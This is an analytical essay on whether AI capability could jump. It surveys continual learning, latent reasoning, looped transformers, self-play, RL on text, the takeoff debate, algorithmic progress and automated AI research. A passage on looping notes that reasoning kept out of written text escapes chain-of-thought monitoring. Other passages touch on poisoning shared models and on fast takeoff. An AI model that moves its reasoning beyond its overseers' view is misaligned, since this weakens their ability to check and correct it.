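Public scores cover only what labs choose to release. OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss includes an internal model that, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, is a further step beyond GPT-6.2. Cotra and Denain left this model out of their fit, so the sevenfold acceleration doesn't depend on it. Its low loss is some evidence that the improvement had not stopped by November, though pretraining loss doesn't show how well the model works after RL.

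Anthropic has also kept strong models to itself. *Anthropic Risk Report*, another post on Don't Worry About the Vase, discusses the company's August 2026 report on a model called Model 2. On a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Scores on this test don't always rise with each new model, since Mythos 5 came after Mythos Preview and scored lower, so Model 2's eight-point gain over Mythos Preview may mean less than its size suggests. A model specialised for internal work could also do well on the test without being much better in general.

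The hidden lead looks smaller on Anthropic's general index. In METR's chart, two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay infers that each pair came from the same pretrained model. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the index's recent rate of 29 points a year. Models that METR's chart doesn't include could have a larger lead.

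Even a short delay before release could create an apparent jump almost as big as o1's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reasoning trend gains about 7 points on the ECI in six months, so if a lab held a model back for that long while the public frontier stood still, releasing it would raise the public record by that amount.

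## Candidate methods beyond today's reasoning training

Labs may also have new training methods they haven't published. Researchers have published early versions of several methods meant to let a model keep learning after release, reason without putting every step into words, set its own practice problems, or practise reasoning on ordinary text. If it worked, each method could raise ability once, speed up later progress, or only reduce the compute needed for the same ability.

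### Learning on the job

Developers freeze a model's parameters when they release it. Praising a chatbot doesn't change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and its apparent memory is a separate database that the model can consult like an attached file. The parameters change only when the developer issues an update, which happens every few weeks to months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026).

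Continual learning would let a deployed model keep what it learns during use. The simplest version leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation could make a model function as if it were learning on the job. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that changing the parameters could do more, because the model could form abstractions it didn't have before. Notes alone may not give a model a new skill, just as they don't enable a person to play the violin.

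Changing a model's parameters to improve one skill can weaken others, because the same parameters serve many skills. Training a model on one hospital's records, for example, might make it worse at programming. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a remedy in which the model learns from its own answers. It first answers with a worked example in its prompt, then learns to give the same kind of answer without the example. Because the answers are in the model's own style, the training disrupts its existing skills less.

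*Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) found that models forget more when the new training text is less like what they would write. In its method, a larger model rewrites the training text to suit the small model. After three small models were trained this way on medical material, their average scores across 14 benchmarks of other abilities barely fell. Nobody has published a comparable result for a leading model that learns from its work every day for years.

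Cost is another obstacle if each customer's model learns different things. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, and a provider can't process customers' requests together if their models differ. An add-on with 0.1% as many parameters would take up only a gigabyte, but it might not be able to store everything the model learns in a year. Sharing one set of parameters avoids the expense, but a malicious user could then train harmful behavior into everyone's model.

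### Whether broad training is enough

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks the way labs use RL is evidence that models can't yet learn on the job as people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points to the companies that build environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't practice in advance with every program they might need. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. He sees the same problem in robotics. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with little practice, so the hardware is good enough, but developers have to collect data from a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry.

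Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thinks this misses the point because each lab prepares its slides differently, and it isn't worth building a training pipeline for every small task in every lab. He accepts that it makes sense to teach models common tools once, during training, but says most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company.

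A reader commenting on the essay suggests that enough varied RL might teach agents to handle unfamiliar environments, much as pretraining gave models common sense without teaching them each fact about the world separately. A model that has practised in thousands of environments might learn to take notes in an unfamiliar one and work out what to do. Learning within the context window would then be good enough to count as continual learning.

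GPT-6 Astra provides evidence for both sides. Raschka cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs so that its models could practise using them, which is the skill-by-skill training that Patel describes. But Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalisation on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can use only what they have rehearsed. However, it is only one benchmark, and Astra's lead over other models on an index of coding tasks was not large. Solving an unfamiliar puzzle also takes far less accumulated experience than knowing how a particular laboratory works. Narrow training isn't enough, since Cheng and colleagues found that RL on maths alone made models worse at many other things.

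The same reader suggests that AI could also run today's training on itself. A company's agents might learn from their own transcripts and from customers that they are bad at some task, then build environments for it, run RL, and install the improved model. Even if they needed 1,000 times as much practice as a person, 10,000 copies could learn a skill that takes a person 100 hours by practising for ten hours each. This wouldn't work for skills such as winning a war, because 1,000 copies can't be sent to practise in 1,000 different wars. The method also still needs a reliable grader, and the developer pays for a new round of RL each time.

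Continual learning would more plausibly speed up progress than suddenly raise ability. When a lab first turns it on, the model is no more capable than before, but it then improves as it works. Copies could also pool what they learn, so ten thousand agents each working for one day would together gain about 40 working years of experience.

Much of that experience would overlap, though. If one job in 10,000 contains a particular lesson, 1,000 agents doing one job each have about a 10% chance of finding it. A million agents would find it around 100 times, but only the first discovery would add much. Patel therefore expects diminishing returns. He also expects the ability itself to arrive gradually. He predicts that a crude version will come first, that other labs will quickly imitate it, and that it will take another 5 to 10 years before models learn as well as people do.

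### Reasoning in activations

A model that writes out its reasoning has to put every step into words. For each token, it computes a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that the network refines layer by layer. It converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks a token. At the next step, the model can look up some earlier intermediate results, but its new input is the chosen token, not the final hidden state.

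Latent reasoning skips the conversion into words and feeds the hidden state back in. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this, in slightly different notation, as

$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x), e_1, \dots, e_t\big), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

Here $E(x)$ is the question as lists of numbers, and $e_1$ to $e_t$ are the latent steps so far. The network $F_\theta$ computes a new hidden state $h_t$, and $g$ either adapts it to serve as an input or passes it on unchanged. After a set number of these steps, the model writes its answer in ordinary text. One system, Coconut, learns to do this by replacing more and more of its written reasoning with latent steps. Another, CODI, learns to compress a written chain of thought into a few latent steps.

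Reasoning in hidden states is attractive because they can hold far more information than tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold about 65,000. Much of that capacity is probably redundant, but a model might use some of it to consider several possibilities at once without committing to one.

Each latent step takes about as much compute as a written token, so the method saves compute only if the model needs fewer latent steps than it would written tokens. Training also takes longer per latent step than per written token. A network can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, but it has to compute latent steps one at a time because each depends on the one before.

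Researchers are still trying to close the gap between latent and written reasoning, as in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026). Standard RL hasn't helped latent reasoning much, according to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026). One likely reason is that GRPO adjusts token probabilities, but a model calculates a hidden state rather than sampling it, so there is no probability to raise.

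### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer is a smaller step in this direction. It still writes its reasoning in text, but it passes each token's hidden state through some of its layers more than once. Raschka's example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, has 22 layers and runs the whole stack twice. It stores the parameters of a 22-layer model but needs about as much compute to run as a 44-layer one. The extra passes improve a model's results on multi-step maths problems but don't let it store more facts.

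Many early comparisons favoured looping because the looped model used more compute than its rival. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared models at equal compute and found that looped models did worse. They estimate that running a group of layers $r$ times is worth about $r^{0.46}$ separate groups, so four passes are worth less than two separate groups. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes did as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

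*SMELT* (2026) reached a different result with mixture-of-experts models, which store many groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice, made the layers narrower to offset the extra compute, and added experts to restore the lost parameters. When compute, parameters and memory for earlier tokens were all closely matched, looping reduced the training compute needed to reach the same loss by 6.8% to 18%. The advantage grew with compute, in tests on models with up to 54 billion parameters. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) also found that looped mixture-of-experts models beat compute-matched ordinary ones at all four sizes it tested.

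An 18% saving is useful, but if training compute grows fourfold a year, it equals only about seven weeks of growth, and a 6.8% saving equals less than three.

Looping is nevertheless the one method here that companies have openly put into a large model. In November 2026, the Chinese lab Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and runs a group of its layers twice. Z.ai says the model is as intelligent as models with two to three trillion parameters, but Maier (2026) points out in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that the announcement contained no benchmark scores. By Schwethelm and colleagues' rule, even if GLM-5.4 ran every layer twice, it would only match a model with about a trillion parameters. Their rule comes from much smaller models without mixture-of-experts layers and describes loss, so it may understate gains in reasoning.

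Le Fil IA's *Z AI lance GLM-5.4* (2026), an article on a French news site written by AI agents, gives results for a smaller test model with 30 billion parameters. With about 10% more training compute, looping raised the model's score from 19% to 30% on a maths competition and from 48% to 56% on GPQA Diamond. The looped model also does more arithmetic for every token it generates, so part of the gain comes from extra test-time compute. Thinking Machines Lab runs the middle layers of its Inkling 2 Mini three times. The company says this lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens (quoted in Willison, *GLM-5.4*, 2026).

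The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI's Astra is looped too. Raschka considers this likely but unconfirmed, and thinks better training recipes and data explain most of Astra's gains. OpenAI's Pachocki said only that the depth of computation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers said the company had limited how much looping it uses. Developers monitor agents by reading their chains of thought, so they can check less of the reasoning when more of it happens outside the text.

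Labs now use looping mainly to cut costs. Full latent reasoning could produce a one-time gain in ability, because each step could do more work, but only if it overtook written reasoning in large models and somebody found a way to apply RL to it. For the rate of progress to increase, its advantage would have to keep growing with scale. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, which are too small to show whether that would happen in leading models.

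### AlphaZero and the value of perfect rules

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. For any position, its network estimated how promising each legal move was and who was likely to win. Before each move, a search used these estimates to explore about 800 continuations, which produced a better set of move probabilities than the network's first guess. AlphaZero played whole games against itself in this way and then trained its network on them by reducing

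$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a .$$

The first term is the error in the predicted result $v$ relative to the actual result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities $p_a$ match the search's improved ones, $\pi_a$. (The full formula also has a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large.) As the network learned to play the search's moves without searching, each new search started from better guesses and found even better moves.

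AlphaZero began with random play and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero had improved very quickly, but this result corresponds to a lead of only about 50 rating points, because chess programs were already far better than people.

The method depended on having the exact rules of the game. A program could use them to determine the winner automatically and without error, so AlphaZero couldn't earn rewards by fooling a grader. The rules also determined the position after any move, so AlphaZero could look ahead and play tens of millions of games in simulation. Playing against itself kept the games suitably difficult, since its opponent was always about as good as it was. Everything it needed to know followed from the rules, so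 it never had to observe the outside world.

### Models that set their own problems

Language models can use the same idea if they invent tasks as well as solve them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) trains one model to do both. The model might write a short program, choose an input and try to predict the output, which a computer can check by running the program. Training rewards the model for solving tasks and for proposing ones that are difficult but learnable. One such rule gives the proposer no reward if all attempts at a task fail or all succeed, and otherwise a reward equal to the fraction that fail. If seven of eight attempts fail, the reward is 0.875.

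Such a system could keep producing tasks near the edge of its ability. RL needs these tasks, and they are slow and expensive for people to make. But the tasks are limited to those a program can check. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) is an attempt to extend self-play to long tasks by breaking the reward into parts that a program can check.

Another model usually has to grade conversation and other open-ended work. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) improved models without any training data, especially at conversation, but notes that the quality of the grader's judgment limits how good the model can get. Chess programs don't have this problem because the rules determine who wins. *G-Zero* (2026) describes another danger, model collapse, in which a model gets worse as it trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output.

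Self-play also takes a lot of compute. AlphaZero trained on about 44 million games of chess. If an agent's task takes a million tokens, 44 million tasks take 44 trillion tokens, around 340 times as many as OpenAI's agents used in solving the Navier–Stokes problem. A language model starts with far more knowledge than AlphaZero did, so it may need far fewer tasks. But many of the tasks it invents will be flawed, too easy or too similar to earlier ones, and it has to attempt each task several times to find out which.

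If self-play works, it would most plausibly speed up progress in maths, programming and other fields with dependable checkers. Better models would generate better problems, so training would no longer have to wait for people to write harder ones. In fields without such checkers, improvement would stop at the limit of what the grader could judge, which would look more like a single gain than a lasting speed-up. Published work on self-play in language models has mostly used small models. Leading labs may have done more in private, but they haven't published evidence that self-play produces large gains in their best models.

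### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

Internet text can be used for RL without specially written questions, because a program can check a model's prediction against the text that actually follows. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach. The model sees the start of a text, writes a chain of thought about what comes next, and earns a reward if it predicts the next token correctly. If a physics textbook works through a calculation and the next token is the result, a model that does the calculation first is more likely to get it right, so training reinforces doing the calculation.

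Dong and colleagues found that the method made next-token predictions markedly more accurate, that accuracy kept rising with training compute, and that the resulting model was a better starting point for ordinary RL.

*RLP* (2025) replaces the right-or-wrong score with a finer one and applies it during pretraining. It rewards a chain of thought $c$ for making the actual next token $x$ more probable than it would have been without the thought:

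$$r = \ln p(x \mid \text{text}, c) - \ln p(x \mid \text{text}).$$

If thinking raises the probability of the correct token from 20% to 50%, the reward is about 0.92. A thought that lowers the probability earns a negative reward. The model can therefore learn even when no attempt predicts the token exactly. Ordinary RL failed on Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles because the model had no successful attempts to learn from.

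The main obstacle is compute. In ordinary pretraining, the model processes each token of text once. If it makes eight attempts at predicting that token and thinks for 500 tokens each time, it writes 4,000 tokens to learn from one. The compute needed for ordinary pretraining on 10 trillion tokens would then cover only about 2.5 billion, or very roughly 25,000 books. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict a whole segment of text instead of a single token. If each segment is 50 tokens long, the model writes 80 tokens for each token of text instead of 4,000. But a good prediction of a whole segment rarely matches it word for word, so the grader has to judge whether the meaning is the same. That brings back some of the uncertainty the method was meant to remove.

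Much text is also poor practice for reasoning. Reasoning can't help a model predict whether a meeting in a story will take place on Tuesday or Thursday, and a model can complete a common phrase without it. Developers could save compute by training only on tokens that are hard to predict but that reasoning helps with, if they can find those tokens without using much compute.

Some sceptics doubt that the approach is worthwhile however much compute it gets, because labs already know how to improve next-token prediction by training bigger models on more text, and that may always be more efficient. This is a good objection if the aim is lower loss. The stronger case for the method is that it might teach reasoning about law, medicine, history and everything else people write about, where today's RL has few reliable graders. How widely the reasoning generalised would then matter more than a modest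 gain in prediction.

If the method worked, it would most plausibly produce a one-time rise in ability across many fields at once. Labs have already used RL to make large gains in maths and code, and this method would let them look for similar gains wherever there is good text. After that rise, progress would again depend on how fast compute and methods improved. Published tests have used models with at most about 14 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of GLM-5.4, and a large test would be expensive. A lab would probably start with the most useful text and expand as compute got cheaper, so even a broad gain could be spread over several models.

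## Whether a new method would arrive as a jump

A method much better than today's could still arrive gradually if its early versions are weak and several companies improve it in small steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this dispute to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson defended gradual progress against Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took up Hanson's side.

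### Christiano's argument for gradual arrival

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues from how people normally improve a technology. Better AI is worth a lot of money, so many developers search for it, and they are unlikely to all miss a huge improvement that is easy to make. A slightly worse version of a method is also easier to work out than the best version, so somebody will probably build the worse one first. People will use it as soon as it is a little better than what they have. Rivals will then copy and improve it, so the next record will be only slightly higher.

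Progress could still be extremely fast. Christiano's test for a "slow" takeoff is that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

The argument can fail in two ways. If no useful weak version of the method comes first, capability jumps, even if every rival copies the method within a week. If weak versions come first but rivals can't copy them, capability doesn't jump, but one company pulls steadily further ahead.

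### Yudkowsky's replies

In a series of written debates with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has precursors, but denied that this makes its effects gradual. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile of uranium and graphite that could not quite sustain one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aeroplane, but the prototypes were not working aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of its speed. An AI with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may likewise have far less than 95% of the ability, and an even smaller share of the effect on the world.

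Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains very similar to ours but not even a tenth of our technology. A few genetic changes produced a mind that could learn physics and build power stations, although evolution had selected it for tasks such as making hand axes. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a design can sometimes improve ability in many fields at once. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers work on usefulness directly and would achieve the intermediate gains. Yudkowsky thinks Christiano is explaining away the one relevant example and then assuming that progress is smooth.

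The human case shows that a jump in general ability is possible, but it is only one example, and it came from a process very unlike a company's research programme. Gradualists also argue that Yudkowsky's reasoning would apply equally to solar panels, rockets and computer chips, where abrupt progress is uncommon.

Events since 2021 support one of Christiano's predictions, that AI would become economically important before it became superhuman at everything. One later contributor to the debate guessed that, on the fast-takeoff view, AI revenue just before takeoff could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. If each factor of ten in that range was equally likely, passing $10 billion without a takeoff rules out half of the probability. Anthropic alone now spends about $40 billion a year on compute. But this evidence is about language models, and a different kind of AI might not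 follow the same path.

### A brain-like learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes the most detailed case for such a path in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, which he defines as the ability to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex.

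Byrnes cites the cortex as proof that such an algorithm exists. It is a fairly uniform sheet of about 100 million repeating units, and the design of the whole brain fits in a small genome. People learned to farm, do science and build rockets without any change to that design. Byrnes guesses that an AI with a similar algorithm could learn to think at human level and speed on a single gaming graphics card, even when trained from scratch.

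He also expects very little warning. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he thinks researchers will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. That would take at most about two years, and a single training run might go from the first impressive result to superintelligence within a week. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. An algorithm that has to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did, would be useless for most of its development and would attract little attention until it could do something language models can't.

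Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would have found such an algorithm already by listing simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases. He also predicts that language models will remain research aids comparable to a search engine, which looks doubtful now that OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. His argument about the cortex doesn't depend on that prediction, but the better language models get, the smaller the jump from them to a new kind of AI would be.

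### Greenblatt's answer

In a 2025 reply to Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he expects weak versions of any new algorithm to come first, perhaps combined with language models, which would make the gains more continuous. He also expects the first working versions to need enormous amounts of compute. He thinks that more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research.

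An algorithm with a simple core can still be slow to develop. Greenblatt says a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet the field took many years to get them this far. Byrnes asks what the bottleneck would be, since takeoff would be gradual only if some problem stayed slow to fix. Greenblatt answers that it would be efficiency, because the first version of the algorithm might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take time.

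Greenblatt's own figures show how much depends on this. He puts a skilled person about 2 standard deviations above the median in a field and a strongly superhuman AI about 7.5 above it. Near the level of top humans, he expects ten times the compute to add about 1.2 standard deviations, so covering the whole distance would take

$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

times as much compute. If skilled human performance takes one gaming card, a lab could supply that immediately, since xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. If it takes 10,000 chips, the lab would need 380 million. A jump is therefore plausible only if the first version that works is already very efficient, or if somebody makes it efficient before anyone thinks of using a large cluster.

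Another commenter argued that evolution improves brains through small changes that each have to be useful, so partial versions of the brain's algorithm would probably be useful too. Someone replied that researchers may not rediscover the parts in the same order. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

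### Breaks in design and breaks in performance

A new method can replace an old one without a jump in what AI can do. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned to play games by planning ahead. Language models, which work very differently, soon overtook such systems in importance. Byrnes regards this change as a major break. Greenblatt agrees that the designs differ but sees no large jump in benchmark scores or other practical measures.

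One participant in these discussions suggested why performance might often rise smoothly even through a complete change of design. A new approach starts out promising in theory but bad in practice. People tinker with it and adopt it once it is slightly better than the old one.

Suppose the old method gains 14 points a year on the ECI, and a new one starts 30 points behind but gains 40 a year. It catches up after about 14 months. From then on, the record rises by 40 points a year, which is a trend break without a jump. If the developer releases a model only every six months, the first release to beat the old method could be up to 13 points ahead of the old trend, or about 11 months of progress. For a ten-year jump, the new method would have to go from worse than the old one to 140 points better between two releases.

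### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Yudkowsky's favourite example from AI is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It contained few new ideas but was far better than earlier programs. In October 2015 it beat a professional player 5–0, at a time when the other top programs played like strong amateurs. DeepMind also tested it against those programs with a handicap of four extra stones for them at the start, and AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the best. Go programs had been improving by roughly one stone a year, so AlphaGo was at least four years ahead of the trend. That is a bigger lead than o1's 1.4 years on the ECI, though it was confined to one game.

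Christiano's explanation is that few people had invested much in Go programs, so a well-funded team could make a lot of progress at once. Chess is a good test of this, because people had competed to write better chess programs for decades. AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish was only about 50 rating points, and top chess programs had been gaining roughly 50 points a year. So a similar method from the same company was four or more years ahead in Go and about one year ahead in chess. But strong chess players often draw, which makes rating differences smaller, so competition may not explain the whole contrast.

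Work on language models now resembles work on computer chess, since several rich companies are trying hard to improve the models. Research on brain-like algorithms looks more like Go research before AlphaGo, with small groups testing toy models. Christiano's premise that many developers are searching is therefore weakest for the kind of method Byrnes expects.

A program can also move quickly through the range of human ability within a single training run. In a run of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, the program's rating rose from about 2,400 at hour 15 to 4,000 at hour 40. Greenblatt estimates that the first rating matches roughly the thousandth-best human player and that the second is somewhat above the best. The total compute used grew less than threefold between those points, which is close to Byrnes's scenario. Greenblatt warns that progress within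 one run can look misleadingly fast, and a larger version of the program seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. AlphaGo had already beaten the best players by then, so there was no comparable jump in the public record.

### How large the advances have been

In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that companies often find algorithmic improvements that cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 1.2, sometimes by a factor of 2, and occasionally by a factor of about 10. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), another essay by Byrnes, quotes him. The table shows how long a lab would need to get the same benefit from training compute that grows fourfold a year.

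| Improvement | Gain in efficiency | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.2 times | 7 weeks |
| Medium | 2 times | 6 months |
| Very large | 10 times | 20 months |
| Transformer, at the scale of 2017 | 77 times | 3.1 years |
| Needed for a ten-year jump | about 1,000,000 times | 10 years |

Methods improve at the same time as compute grows, so each advance is really worth somewhat less time than this.

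The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions made pretraining more efficient between 2012 and 2023. An earlier estimate had put the total gain at 22,000-fold. They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. The separate gains from all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, multiply to 21.7-fold, but combining the changes gave only 7.9-fold.

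The large gains depended on scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower loss that took more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the largest budgets gave 77-fold for 2017 and, for an early version of the Transformer, 352-fold for 2023. A better balance between model size and data, which researchers worked out in 2022, added a factor of 3.7. Measured in orders of magnitude, these two advances made up 88% of the 3,360-fold progress that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

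These are long extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters. But if they are roughly right, a few rare inventions produced most of the progress, which is evidence against steady progress through small improvements. They also show that a new method would need a very large gain to count as a jump, since even the most important design change in a decade, a 77-fold gain, equalled about three years of growth in compute.

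An advantage that grows with scale can make a jump either more or less likely. A method that looks mediocre in small tests could surprise the lab that eventually runs it on a large cluster, and Gundlach and colleagues think some methods might do worse at small scale and better at large scale. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a sudden improvement in such algorithms can't deliver its full benefit until developers have enough compute to use it. It also suggests that researchers may have found these algorithms because they were scaling up compute at the time. If so, future algorithms might not depend on scale in the same way. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding of scale dependence as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress into the future.

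Byrnes draws a more alarming lesson from the same history. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than a factor of ten since 2018. Researchers therefore seem to approach a method's limit soon after they start using it, which would leave little time between a brain-like algorithm's first success and its mature form. Byrnes admits that the analogy isn't strong evidence. Language models also improved a lot after 2018 through more compute, better data and RL, so they didn't reach their full ability quickly even with an efficient core algorithm. He replies that a brain-like algorithm would need little compute and wouldn't depend on training data, but nobody has built one to test this.

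### How quickly rivals catch up

Reasoning models are a recent test of how long a company can keep a new method to itself. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 with a score of 135.8 in Epoch AI's data. DeepSeek's R1 reached 139.7 a little over four months later. The table shows how long other companies took to beat o1-preview and later OpenAI models.

| OpenAI model | First rival to score higher | Delay |
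|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
| o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 months |
| o3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 months |

Small differences in score can change these delays a lot. xAI's Grok 4, for example, came within 0.2 points of o3 after less than three months. Some rivals had probably started similar work before OpenAI's release, so the delays measure how fast they caught up rather than how long copying takes. Still, no OpenAI model here stayed ahead for much more than half a year.

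Followers can also use less compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek's V3 used 2.8 million GPU-hours in its final training run, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 30.8 million on more powerful chips. V3 came out five months later and scored four points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in about 7 to 10 months, compared with about two years at the older estimate of a factor of three per year. One reader objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute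 to make up for inefficient methods.

A jump could still happen even if other developers copied the new method quickly. Fast copying would shorten the time one company could exploit the jump alone, but it would also spread the new ability to more developers before governments had time to respond.

### A method kept secret

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company might keep better algorithms or data to itself, or find improvements that work only with its own models and hardware. Smaller developers would then catch up more slowly, but they would still catch up eventually if the rest of the field kept improving.

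Suppose a company finds a method that doubles its progress from 14 to 28 ECI points a year and releases nothing for a year. Its next model would be 14 points above the trend, which outsiders would see as a jump of one year's progress. A jump of ten years' progress after the same year of secrecy would need an extraordinary method, one that gained 154 points in that year, or 11 times the normal rate.

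Keeping such a method secret would also be expensive for a company that needs income to pay for its compute. It could sell a weaker model and keep the best one for its own research, but any release gives rivals information. For example, rivals could see from OpenAI's o1 charts that both RL and longer thinking worked, even though OpenAI hadn't published its training method. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would be easier to hide, because a small group that needs few chips has little reason to sell anything early.

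A secret method that gets out will still favour whoever has the most compute if it works best at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that big developers have gained much more from algorithmic progress than small ones. A rival with the method but a hundredth of the compute might get only a fraction of the benefit.

### How likely forecasters think a breakthrough is

Few people in this debate have given probabilities. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, suggested a chance of "maybe like 8%/yr" for a breakthrough such as reasoning in hidden states or continual learning. He meant a breakthrough that would lead, with scaling and refinement, to AI coders better than any human within a year or two. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the chance of at least one such breakthrough would be 22% over three years and 34% over five. Greenblatt's count of about one massive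 advance per decade implies a similar yearly rate.

Greenblatt also thought that, if AI capable of fully automating AI research arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that language models will be the key method. In the other 35% of cases, he expected some other method to arrive, also fairly continuously. He thought the whole takeoff would mostly likely take six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. Byrnes guessed that human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away and expected a sudden takeoff when it came, but he gave no probability for a jump.

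These numbers are judgments, and nobody has a good way to check them. They also refer to different events. The breakthrough Kokotajlo describes could take a year or two to have its full effect, so his 8% includes cases that would show up as a steep break in the trend rather than a jump. The chance of a jump between one model and the next must be lower than that, unless the developer kept the work secret until it was finished.

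## Whether AI that does AI research could turn steady gains into a jump

If AI speeds up AI research, ordinary improvements could arrive so close together that they amount to a jump without any single breakthrough. People often call the runaway version of this an intelligence explosion.

### From test-time compute to better algorithms

A lab can use test-time compute for research by running agents that write code, set up experiments and analyse the results. Some of this work yields algorithms that reach the same ability with less compute. The lab can then run more agents, or more capable ones, on the same chips in the next round of research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that automating it could add the equivalent of millions more.

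Labs have already automated part of AI research. According to GovAI, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were writing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI.

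### When the loop accelerates

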